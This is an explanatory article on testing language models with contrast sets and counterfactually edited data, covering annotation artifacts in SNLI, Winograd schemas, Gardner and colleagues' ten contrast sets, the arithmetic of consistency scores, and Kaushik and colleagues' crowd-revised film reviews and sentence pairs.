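# Contrast sets and counterfactual datasets: testing language models with small edits, and why the edits alone do not explain a model

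## What ordinary test sets miss and what small edits can reveal

A contrast set is a group of test items for a language model, made up of one item from an existing test and a few close variants. The variants are written by changing the original slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes. If a model answers the original correctly but repeats that answer on a variant where it is wrong, its success on the original is weaker evidence that it can do the task. Researchers have also trained models on items edited this way, called counterfactually augmented data, in the hope of making the models more robust. Both practices respond to a weakness in the usual way of testing models.

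### Gold labels and predictions

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. In sentiment analysis, the text is often a film review and the labels are "positive" and "negative". Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, illustrate the task with real review sentences and the outputs of an imagined model. The correct label for "The year's best and most unpredictable comedy" is "positive", and the model gives it a probability of 0.91. The correct label for "Handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" is "negative", but the model gives it a probability of only 0.18 and so returns "positive".

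The gold label is the answer people consider correct for an input, and it does not depend on any model. The prediction is the answer a model gives. Accuracy is the share of items on which the prediction matches the gold label.

In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It has to determine whether, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or cannot be true (contradiction). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", while "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral. These sentences come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a 2015 collection of about 550,000 such pairs.

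Developers normally collect a large set of labelled examples, hold back a random portion for measuring accuracy, and train the classifier on the rest. Testing on examples the model has not seen guards against rote learning, but not against a flaw found throughout the collection.

### Patterns that the writers left behind

SNLI has such a flaw because of how people wrote its hypotheses. Crowd workers read a caption from the photo site Flickr and made up three hypotheses for it, one per label. People who do this quickly fall back on habits. To write a contradiction, for example, they can say that someone is sleeping when the caption describes an activity, or change a dog to a cat. The resulting patterns predict the label but have no bearing on the task. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) named them annotation artifacts in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*.

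Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured the effect word by word. For a word *w* and a label *l* they computed

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

the share of a word's occurrences that fall under one label. With three labels of roughly equal size, an uninformative word should come out near one third for each. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times in their count, and 88% of those occurrences fell under contradiction. For "cat" the figure was 84%, and for "Nobody" it was 100%. "Sleeping" and "cat" almost never occur in an entailment example.

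Gururangan and colleagues also found patterns beyond single words. Neutral hypotheses tend to be longer than entailed ones, and 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Some of the workers' habits may come from their instructions. The words "animals" and "outdoors" are typical of entailed hypotheses throughout the corpus, and both appear in the sample that the workers read before they started.

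Gururangan and colleagues tested how well a classifier can do using such patterns alone. They trained a simple one, which registers only words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses without their premises. Without the premise, nobody can tell whether the hypothesis follows from it, yet the classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always giving the most common label scores 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later corpus with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label.

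Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network on only the hypotheses in each of ten datasets. It reached 69.0% on SNLI and did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten. They cautioned, though, that such a result can reflect knowledge about the world rather than the habits of the people who wrote the examples, such as mentioning cats often. One of the six datasets includes questions about whether the participants in an event were sentient, and a model can guess that experts are and a campaign is not.

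Even if the data contain a cue, a model that sees both sentences may not rely on it. To check, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test items into those the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"), then ran three of the best NLI models of the time on each part. The strongest scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is consistent with that conclusion, but items that a word-counting classifier gets wrong may also be harder for other reasons.

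### Why the test set agrees with the flaw

Suppose a model has learned the rule that "sleeping" means contradiction. The rule is right nearly nine times in ten on the training data, and about as often on the test data, because both come from the same workers with the same habits. An item that would expose the rule pairs the premise "A man is asleep on a bench" with the hypothesis "A man is sleeping" and has the gold label entailment. Hardly any such items exist in the training or test data, so the test score barely depends on whether the model can handle them.

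*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses a picture to show how an ordinary test set can miss a model's errors. Examples are dots on a plane, with a winding border between two labels. If the collection has systematic gaps, a much simpler line may separate all the dots in it. A model that learns this line also scores well on held-out examples from the same collection, because they have the same gaps. Collecting more data by the same method adds dots in the same areas and leaves the gaps unfilled.

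Deleting the suspicious examples does not solve the problem either. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a new artifact that predicts those labels instead.

All this dates from before large language models, and one might hope that it has since gone away. It hasn't. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, examined TruthfulQA, a widely used test in which a model chooses between a true and a false answer. A classifier with six surface features of the answers, such as length and the number of negations, picked out the true ones 68.9% of the time without the question, where chance is 50%. (The questions concern popular misconceptions, so a negative answer is often apt, and part of this signal is legitimate.)

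Having language models write the data does not solve the problem either. The 2024 paper *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* reports that a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, compared with 72% on SNLI itself.

Current models can do more without the cues than earlier models could. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, built new NLI items from text published after 1 September 2026, some in the style of MultiNLI and some under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. Eight language models scored between 93% and 98% on the cue-free items, so they can draw the inference. Yet when the researchers deleted every noun, all eight kept more of their above-chance performance on the MultiNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). This suggests that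 capable models also use the cues when they are present, although the two styles differed in other ways too, such as length. A model's score on ordinary MultiNLI items doesn't show whether it used a cue or drew the inference, because both earn the same mark.

### From minimal pairs to Winograd schemas

Separating the two solutions requires items on which they give different answers, and small edits are an easy way to produce such items. The idea is much older than language models. Linguists call two words a minimal pair if they differ in a single sound and mean different things, like "pat" and "bat". Because the words are otherwise identical, the pair shows that the difference between *p* and *b* matters in English. Gardner and colleagues trace the term to Kenneth Pike's manual *Phonemics*, which they date to 1946 (other citations give 1947).

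In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque applied the method to machine understanding. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words and contain a pronoun whose referent changes with those words. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, gives the example of a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase "because it's too big". Here "it" can only sensibly mean the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, who in 1972 gave the example of councillors refusing demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in the other version, because "they" advocated it.

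The design guards against the kind of shortcut that researchers later found in SNLI. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that any clue outside the swapped word favors the same answer in both sentences, so it must be wrong in one of them. For example, a program that always picks the most recently mentioned noun will be right exactly half the time.

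But a minimal pair rules out only explanations based on what it holds constant, so the swapped word can still reveal the answer. If a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can tell what "it" refers to just from the association between racecars and speed. Levesque and colleagues therefore advised replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. In a 2016 competition, no program did much better than chance, but by late 2019 a system had scored 90.1% on the standard collection of 273 sentences. Kocijan and colleagues, three of whom had helped to develop or promote the challenge, concluded that solving the schemas is not a proxy for common sense.

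### Two questions to ask of any edit

Researchers now edit test inputs for several purposes, and the results can look identical. The edits differ in whether they change the gold label and whether they change the model's prediction.

Another review sentence from Madsen and colleagues, "we never feel anything for these characters", has a negative gold label. A crude classifier that predicts "negative" whenever the word "never" occurs and "positive" otherwise would label it correctly. Here are four edits, sorted by what happens to each label.

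| | Prediction changes to positive | Prediction stays negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Gold label changes to positive** | "we always feel something for these characters" (contrast item, answered correctly) | "we never stop feeling for these characters" (contrast item, answered wrongly) |
| **Gold label stays negative** | "we feel nothing for these characters" (adversarial example) | "we never feel anything for these people" (invariance test, passed) |

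Contrast items belong in the top row, whichever way the model answers, because their writer intends the edit to change the gold label. A good model should change its answer too. The crude classifier passes in the top-left cell only because the edit that removed the negative meaning also removed the word "never". Catching this requires an edit that reverses the meaning but keeps "never".

An invariance test uses an edit that preserves meaning, so the prediction should stay the same. These tests cover the bottom row. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) describes one that replaces words like "man" with emoji and keeps the gold label. Adversarial examples belong only in the bottom left cell, where the gold label is unchanged but the prediction has become wrong. People usually find them by searching for them deliberately. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological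 opposite of contrast sets", because an adversarial edit changes the model's answer but not the correct one, while a contrast set changes the correct answer to test whether the model's answer changes too.

A counterfactual explanation is a minimal edit shown to change a given model's prediction and offered as a reason for that prediction. For example, a classifier returned "negative" for the original sentence but would have returned "positive" for the edited one. Edits in the left column qualify. The sentence on the top left could therefore serve as both a contrast item and a counterfactual explanation, which makes the two easy to confuse.

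The table assumes that the model got the original right. If it didn't, an edit can make the model look better than it is. The imagined model in the survey labeled "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" positive. If we change "but unfulfilling" to "and fulfilling", a model that keeps predicting "positive" will be correct even though it didn't respond to the edit. That is a good reason to score the original together with its variants.

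Any competent reader can tell whether "we never stop feeling for these characters" is praise without running a model, and the answer is the same for every classifier. Gardner and colleagues wrote their edits without looking at model outputs, to avoid tailoring them to the quirks of one system. Whether the prediction changes depends on the model, so someone has to run it to find out. If we replace the crude classifier with an equally crude one that predicts "negative" whenever "anything" or "nothing" occurs, the new one also gets the original right. But "we never stop feeling for these characters" moves to the left column and "we feel nothing for these characters" moves to the right, while every sentence stays in its row.

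## Expert-written contrast sets for ten language datasets

No language dataset can cover every possible sentence. In 2020 Gardner and colleagues, a team of 26 researchers led from the Allen Institute for AI, proposed picking individual test items and making small edits to each one to cover the cases close to it. They did this for ten existing datasets. On each, a strong model of the time scored lower on the edited items than on the originals, with drops ranging from under 5 points to over 25.

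### The area around one test item

In the picture of dots on a plane, a contrast set starts from one dot, the pivot, and samples a small circle around it. Write *x* for the pivot, d(x, x′) for the distance between two inputs and ε for the radius of the circle. The circle contains the points

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

where y′ is the gold label of x′. Gardner and colleagues call this collection the local decision boundary around *x*. The term usually means the line separating two labels, but text has no continuous plane to draw a line on, and a list of nearby inputs with their labels does the same job. A contrast set, C(x), is any sample from the collection. Because y′ is a gold label, the boundary in question is the correct one, and the definition involves no model.

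A model comes in only at the scoring stage. If ŷ(x′) is its prediction for x′, the model is consistent on a contrast set when

ŷ(x′) = y′ for every (x′, y′) in C(x),

and its contrast consistency is the percentage of sets for which this holds. The pivot counts as a member of its own set. One wrong answer fails the whole set, and there is no partial credit.

The definition doesn't specify how to measure the distance between two sentences or how to choose the sample. The team left both to experts' judgment, so ε has no numerical value. A variant may also keep the original gold label. In MATRES, one of the ten datasets, the task is to decide which of two events in a news story came first. One sentence says that an astronaut followed a normal career "once" NASA had picked her. The team made one variant by moving the "once" clause to the front, which keeps the order of events the same, and another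 by changing "once" to "before", which reverses it.

### Writing the variants

DROP is a reading test whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic. Crowd workers wrote the questions about passages from Wikipedia articles on American football games, census results and wars. Like the writers of SNLI, they left patterns in the data. The most common answer to a "How many" question is 2, and questions about the order of events tend to follow the order of the passage.

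The team edited DROP in three ways. They added reasoning steps to questions that needed only one, using the kinds of steps found in football questions in the training data. They reversed part of a question's meaning, for example by changing "shortest" to "longest". They also changed the order of events, either by swapping dates in the passage or by changing the order in which the passage or question mentions the events. A model that always picks the first event mentioned as the earliest would do well on the original questions but badly on the edited ones.

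In NLVR2, a model sees two photographs and a sentence, and must decide whether the sentence is true of them. The team could change either the sentence or the photographs. One sentence describes two similarly-colored chow dogs in similar poses, face to face in one image. It becomes false if the dogs become cats, if "two" becomes "three", or if "similarly-colored" becomes "differently-colored". The team also made the original sentence false by replacing one of the photographs.

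The third case is dependency parsing, an older task than the question-answering ones. A dependency parser works out the grammar of a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on. Prepositional phrases are a classic difficulty because they can attach to a verb or a noun. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last two words go with "ate", but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", they go with "spaghetti". The attachment depends only on the meaning of the final noun. The team searched collections of hand-analyzed English sentences for phrases that could attach either way, then rewrote the noun so that the attachment had to change. "They demanded talks with local US commanders" became "They demanded talks with great urgency". They made 150 such pairs, half changing the attachment from verb to noun and half from noun to verb.

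Gardner and colleagues put the usual time at one to three minutes per item, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. Three people wrote and checked the 947 DROP variants in about 16 hours, roughly a minute per variant. An NLVR2 sentence took about thirty seconds and an image two minutes. Parsing took longer, at 10 to 15 minutes per sentence, because few sentences allowed the change, the new noun had to sound natural, and the annotator had to redo part of the grammatical analysis. Film reviews were also slower, and three people spent about 70 hours on 588 of them, or around seven minutes per review.

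### Why experts, and why without a model

Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who built a dataset also write its contrast sets, because they know what it is supposed to test. The team thought this would be hard to explain to crowd workers. Writing the contrast sets takes little effort compared with building the dataset. For the film reviews, the experts' edits can be compared with those that crowd workers had already made for another project.

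Automatic edits can produce some of the examples near a pivot, for instance by paraphrasing it, but changing the gold label automatically is harder. To reliably turn a true sentence about two photographs into a false one, a program would already have to understand the sentence and the photographs, which is the ability being tested.

To avoid tailoring the sets to one system, the team forbids looking at model outputs while writing them. It makes an exception for a handful of early edits, where a model's output can help the team decide which phenomena to spend time on.

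Gardner and colleagues recommend writing contrast sets before a dataset's release, so that its makers commit in advance to what results would satisfy them. Their own sets met this standard only in part, because all ten datasets were already in use and the writers were specialists who knew how existing models behaved. The team acknowledges that sets written after a dataset's release may be biased by existing models.

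### What the models of 2020 scored

For each dataset, the team took a model at or near the best of its day, trained it on the original training data, and tested it on the original items and the variants. The scores are dated, but they show that the relationship between the drop in accuracy and consistency varies across datasets. The rows are ordered from the largest drop in accuracy to the smallest.

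| Dataset | Task | Variants per original | Score on originals | Score on variants | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic over a paragraph | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time and frequency | 1 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| UD English | Attaching prepositional phrases | 1 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| NLVR2 | Judging a sentence about two photographs | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
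| ROPES | Applying a stated cause and effect to a new case | 1 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| Quoref | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 1.7 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions from web searches | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MATRES | Putting two events in order | 1.7 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 1 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Whether an argument supports a claim | 1 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |

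Most of the scores are percentages of correct answers. DROP and Quoref use F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. To measure consistency on these two datasets, Gardner and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its F1 was above 0.8. They warn against comparing rows, since the models, set sizes and editing styles all differ.

The score depends just as much on which kinds of edits the experts chose to write. The team sorted 100 of the DROP variants by type. The model scored 67.5 on questions with added steps, 53.2 on those with a reversed meaning and 47.3 on those with reordered events. A set made only of reorderings would have lowered the score far more than one made only of added steps, so the model's score of 54.2 does not estimate how it does on small edits in general. The low score on reordered events fits the shortcut available in the crowd workers'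 questions, but it is based on only about 25 items.

Extra difficulty in the edited items accounts for little of the model's drop on three of the four datasets where the team tested this. Team members who had not written the items answered at least 100 originals and one variant of each. On film reviews, they scored 94.3 on the originals and 93.9 on the variants, while the model's score fell by 9.6 points. Their score fell from 91.5 to 90.3 on PERSPECTRUM and from 76.0 to 73.0 on ROPES, where the model's fell by 15.2.

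The Quoref result is less clear because people's scores also fell, from 95.2 to 88.4, nearly half of the model's drop of 15.1. People took only four of the datasets, and these did not include the three where model scores dropped most. Some of the DROP edits add a reasoning step, which ought to make a question harder for anyone. But the added steps can't be the main reason for the model's low overall score, because it did best on those questions.

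### The arithmetic of consistency

Five of the datasets have exactly one variant per original, so each contrast set is a pair. Let *a* be the share of originals a model gets right, *b* the share of variants it gets right, and *c* the contrast consistency, which is the share of pairs where it gets both right. If getting one member right were independent of getting the other right, *c* would equal *a* × *b*. *c* cannot be larger than the smaller of *a* and *b*, or smaller than *a* + *b* − 1, which it equals when no pair contains two errors.

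For the film reviews, if the model's errors on the two reviews in a pair were independent, it would get both right in 0.938 × 0.842 = 0.79 of pairs. The observed figure was 0.778. This match is weak evidence of independence, because accuracies this high leave little room for a different result, and the lowest possible value is 0.938 + 0.842 − 1 = 0.78. The observed figure is at the bottom of the possible range (fractionally below it, presumably through rounding), so there were practically no pairs in which the model got both reviews wrong.

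The two reviews in a pair have opposite gold labels, and there are only two labels. A model that gets exactly one of the reviews right must therefore have given both the same label, so its prediction did not change with the edit. The share of such pairs is *a* + *b* − 2*c*, or about 22%.

The parser's results are much further from independence, which predicts 0.647 × 0.460 = 0.30. The observed consistency was 0.173. Even a parser that tossed a coin between the two attachments would get both members right a quarter of the time. The percentages imply these counts for the 150 pairs:

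| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 26 | 71 |
| **Original wrong** | 43 | 10 |

In 114 pairs the parser got exactly one sentence right. Each phrase has two plausible attachments and the edit switches the correct one, so a parser that ignores the edit must get exactly one sentence wrong in every pair. Gardner and colleagues infer that the words "demanded talks with" already bias the parser toward either "demanded" or "talks", and that it attaches the phrase accordingly, whatever comes after "with". The pattern is hard to explain any other way. They also write that the parser is "almost always unable" to change its attachment based on the content of the phrase, which is a little strong, since the attachment apparently did change in the other 36 pairs, 26 of them correctly.

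An ordinary test would probably have missed it. A parser of the same design scored 95.7% on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of analyzed sentences, but that score averages over every word, and most words are easy. A given three-word sequence like "demanded talks with" is rare, so a random test set will seldom contain it twice with different correct attachments.

Errors can also cluster in the same sets, which raises consistency above the value expected if errors were independent. If some passages are hard throughout, a model will tend to fail on both the original and its variants. BoolQ has nearly five variants per original. If the model's errors were independent, its accuracies of 86.1% on the originals and 71.1% on the variants would lead it to answer every question correctly in about one set in six, but it did so in 59.0% of them. Its errors must have been concentrated in a minority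 of the sets.

A low consistency score doesn't by itself show that a model ignores edits. A model that is right 90% of the time, with errors scattered at random, gets every item right in 81% of pairs but only 53% of six-item sets. The parser's consistency score of 17.3 is informative because it is well below what we would expect from its accuracy on the separate items.

### What a pass leaves open

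Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power", meaning that they can show that a model departs from the correct boundary near the pivot but cannot confirm that it follows the boundary. This is because nobody can write and label every input close to a pivot, and the model might get some of the omitted ones wrong. A model counts as consistent on a set only if it gets every answer right, so adding a variant can lower its consistency but never raise it. Measured consistency is therefore an upper bound on what the model would score if someone could test the whole neighborhood.

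A model could pass the PERSPECTRUM contrast set without the intended ability. The variants negate the claim under debate. For example, a question about whether schools should have uniforms becomes one about whether they should ban them, and "Should we live in space?" becomes a question about dropping that ambition. A model that had learned to reverse its answer whenever a claim contains a word like "ban" or "drop" would pass these pairs. It would fail only on a question such as whether schools should drop their ban on uniforms, where the two reversals cancel out.

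To keep the bound from being too favorable to models, the team drew the pivots from the ordinary test set and supplied no contrast sets for training. A model trained on such sets could learn the writers' editing habits, which would repeat the problem with SNLI.

A model's failure on an example is informative only if the gold label is right. People who had not written the edited film reviews disagreed with about 6% of the labels, so a few of the model's apparent errors on those reviews may be labeling mistakes. A model scoring 94% would match the labels about as often as those people did, which would leave little meaningful improvement to measure.

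### Later models on the same sets

Models have since reached that level on the film reviews. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) tested the robustness of more than 20 models in several ways. The best sentiment model they trained scored 95.7% on the edited reviews, compared with 84.2% for the 2020 model and 93.9% for Gardner's human readers. Its score on ordinary test data was 0.3 points higher. On BoolQ's variants, the best model scored 79.3%, up from 71.1% in 2020 but about ten points below its score on ordinary items.

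They measured consistency on fewer models, because training all 19 of their main models three times on each of the ten datasets would have taken 570 training runs. Instead they gave Flan-T5-11B, a language model from Google, an instruction and eight worked examples for each task. Its consistency was well above the 2020 figures on IMDb, ROPES, Quoref and MC-TACO, but it was high only on IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, accuracy improved without a matching gain in consistency. The researchers reported no new parsing result because they could not get reasonable performance on that task by prompting.

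Gupta and colleagues stress that consistency was much lower than the model's score on the original items alone. Part of that gap is arithmetic. The originals belong to the sets, so a model can never pass more sets than it gets originals right, and random errors alone will open a gap between the two. A comparison between models is more informative. Tülu-2-13B, another open model of 2023, was less consistent than Flan-T5 on BoolQ and ROPES even though the two were close in accuracy. Ordinary scores would have ranked them about equal. (Flan-T5 had an advantage in that its training included the original training data for these tasks.)

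Asking the models to reason in writing before answering did not help. It did not raise Flan-T5's consistency on any of the datasets, and taking the most common answer from several such attempts raised it on only two. Models of that generation had far less training in written reasoning, so this result may not hold for current models.

### Right every time

The best current models make few mistakes on simple questions, and researchers at Google have built a test to measure how reliably models answer them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 elementary questions in groups of four, called families. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family consists of a seed question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout. In one question, the model sees a picture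 of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had several tries and any success counted, they solved every family. The strictest measure, family pass^4, requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on repeated tries. On that measure, the five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, and one of the weaker models scored 18.6%.

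If the exponent stands for four tries at each question, passing a family takes sixteen correct answers. A model that was right 97% of the time, with random errors, would pass about 61% of families. The leading models had much higher pass rates, so here too their errors must fall repeatedly on the same few families. Many of those families probably involve pictures, since visual perception mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers.

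Like contrast consistency, family pass^4 gives no credit for a group with any error, but it also requires the model to succeed repeatedly. The classifiers of 2020 always returned the same label for the same text, so one try was enough. A chatbot normally picks its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A chatbot can therefore fail a family because its answers vary between tries or because it always misses one of the four versions. Neither the family score alone nor a contrast set scored on a single try can distinguish these two causes.

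The variations can also work like invariance tests. When rewording a question or rearranging the objects in a picture leaves the correct answer unchanged, a model can pass by repeating its first answer.

Kelly and colleagues also used models to select the questions. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models, all available by mid-2026, got it wrong at least once in four tries. Gardner and colleagues avoided this practice, which makes the questions harder for models than simple questions usually are. A model that scores 97% on them may therefore be right about simple things in general more than 97% of the time.

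## Film reviews and sentence pairs rewritten by crowd workers

Gardner and colleagues kept their contrast sets out of training. They compared their edited film reviews with ones that crowd workers had rewritten for an earlier project, which used edited items for training as well as testing. In that project, described in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers to rewrite thousands of film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs so that the gold label changed. They then trained classifiers on the originals and revisions together, hoping to reduce the classifiers' reliance on spurious features.

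### What makes a feature spurious

A spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. Kaushik and colleagues point out that standard statistical learning cannot distinguish such features from others. Training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label. If "horror" predicts a negative review as reliably as "awful" does, both words are equally useful to the classifier.

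Kaushik and colleagues call an association spurious if it is due to confounding, for example because a third factor influences both the feature and the label. We can test this by imagining that only the feature changes and asking whether the label still fits. Photographs of seagulls often show a beach, but if we replace the beach with a parking lot, the bird is still a seagull.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, applies the same check to "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, "pizza" and "amazing" will both correlate with positive labels. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Counting words in the dataset would not reveal this difference. Eisenstein's main conclusion is that nobody can usefully define spuriousness without knowledge of the task, and in the 2019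 project the crowd workers supplied that knowledge.

Some bad shortcuts are not spurious in this sense. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) contrasts "Titanic" with "not". "Titanic" may be associated with positive reviews only because search engines return positive reviews of famous films. "Not" affects the sentiment, and human readers need it too, but a classifier that treats every "not" as negative will misread "not bad at all".

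### The rewriting task

Workers recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw a review and the label it should have after editing. They had to make a few changes so that the new label fitted, keep the text coherent, and change nothing unnecessarily. The last instruction protects words that are irrelevant to the label. Without it, a worker could make a negative review of a horror film positive by turning it into a rave about a romance, even though the sentiment can change without changing the genre.

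Kaushik and colleagues started with a collection of 50,000 IMDb reviews. They excluded the longest fifth, drew 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive, and had two workers revise each one to change its sentiment. The researchers inspected every revision by hand over four weeks and rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the sentiment had not changed. They approved no revision for 60 reviews and kept one approved revision at random for each of the other 2,440. They split the resulting pairs into 1,707 for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

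Each SNLI pair needed four revisions, because there are two sentences to edit and two other labels to aim for. Workers rewrote only the hypothesis in one task and only the premise in the other. Three different workers then judged whether each new label was right, and the researchers checked the cases where the three disagreed. About 9% of the originals were dropped because they lacked valid revisions of all four kinds, leaving 2,266 originals and 9,064 revisions. The project cost $10,778, at 65 cents per revision and 15 cents per check. In pilot studies, workers took about five minutes to revise a film review, a little less than the experts later took.

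Many of the edits swap one adjective for another, but others are less direct. One worker changed a fantastic underwater world to one that "is supposed to be fantastic", implying that it falls short. Another put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and added "who are they kidding?" A third raised a rating from 3 stars to 8 and called a scene in a sports movie one of the "wildest" instead of one of the "worst".

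The SNLI edits often depend on a single detail. One premise describes an older man with glasses, and the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" contradicts it. Workers changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" for entailment and "The man wears bifocals" for neutral. In another pair, a man stands on a river bank and the hypothesis is that he is fishing, which may or may not be true. A worker gave him "only a camera", which makes the pair a contradiction.

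Two workers given the same review mostly edited different words. On average, both changed only 25.5% of the positions that either changed. The overlap was 41.6% in the shortest reviews and 16.2% in the longest. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that comparing originals with revisions shows which parts of a text are causally relevant. But with so little overlap, the fact that one worker left a word unchanged doesn't show that the word is irrelevant.

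### Originals against revisions

Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier, and the table gives results for two of them. The linear classifier assigns each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was trained on a large body of general text before it was trained on reviews. The figures are percentages of correct answers on the 488 original test reviews and their revisions.

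| Training reviews | Linear, originals | Linear, revisions | BERT, originals | BERT, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revisions | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 revisions | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

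The edits changed many of the linear classifier's answers. If it had given every revision the same answer as the original, it would have been wrong on the revision of each original it got right, and would have scored 20% rather than 51%. Where its answer did not change, the words that the worker had left in place presumably outweighed the new ones. The classifier was therefore not guessing, although 51% is about what guessing would score with two labels.

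Training on eleven times as many originals raised the linear classifier's score on revisions by only ten points. The score of Naive Bayes, another classifier that works from word counts, fell from 47.3% to 42.8%. BERT did much better on the revisions even with the smaller training set. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that it benefited from its earlier training on other text, where the accidental patterns in film reviews may not have held.

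These results are from 2019, but researchers still test models on the revised reviews, and some newer scores differ in puzzling ways. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *CoBA* that a BERT model of the same size, trained without added data, scored 52.3% on the human-edited test set. That is 30 points below the lowest comparable figure in the table and closer to the linear classifier's score. A difference in training or in the test items may be responsible.

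Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether the words that the workers left alone predicted the label. They deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews and trained models on the remainder, which should be compatible with either label. The linear classifier still got 57.8% of the intact test reviews right, and a small neural network trained from scratch got 60.2%, so the leftover words did weakly predict the label. BERT got 49.2%, no better than guessing.

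### How pairing cancels a link

The linear classifier trained on the original reviews gave large negative weights to "horror", "script" and "minutes", and large positive weights to "romantic" and "especially". Training on originals and revisions together brings such weights close to zero. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that "horror" occurs in 100 original reviews, 70 of them negative, and that the workers never add or remove the word. Suppose also that "awful" occurs in 100 originals, 90 of them negative, and that the workers mostly delete it when making a review positive and sometimes add it when making one negative.

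| Reviews containing the word | Positive | Negative | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "horror", originals | 30 | 70 | 70% |
| "horror", revisions | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| "horror", both together | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| "awful", originals | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| "awful", revisions | 10 | 60 | 86% |
| "awful", both together | 20 | 150 | 88% |

Each of the 70 negative horror reviews gets a positive revision that still contains "horror", and each of the 30 positive ones gets a negative revision that does too. The combined data therefore has 100 positive and 100 negative horror reviews, so the word no longer predicts the label. The same is true for any starting numbers, because a word that the workers leave untouched in *p* positive and *n* negative originals occurs in *p* + *n* reviews under each label in the combined data. "Awful" keeps its link with negative reviews because the workers changed it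 along with the sentiment.

Rewriting examples doesn't require knowing in advance which words are the problem, whereas deleting examples with suspicious words does. The second row also helps explain why the linear classifier did so badly on originals after training only on revisions. In the revisions, the link between "horror" and sentiment is reversed.

The cancellation is exact only if the workers leave the word alone every time. Kaushik and colleagues write that humans "never edit" the irrelevant words their linear classifier relied on, but they list "even" as one of those words. By their own count, "even" is among the ten words workers most often removed when making a review positive, and among the ten they most often inserted in either direction.

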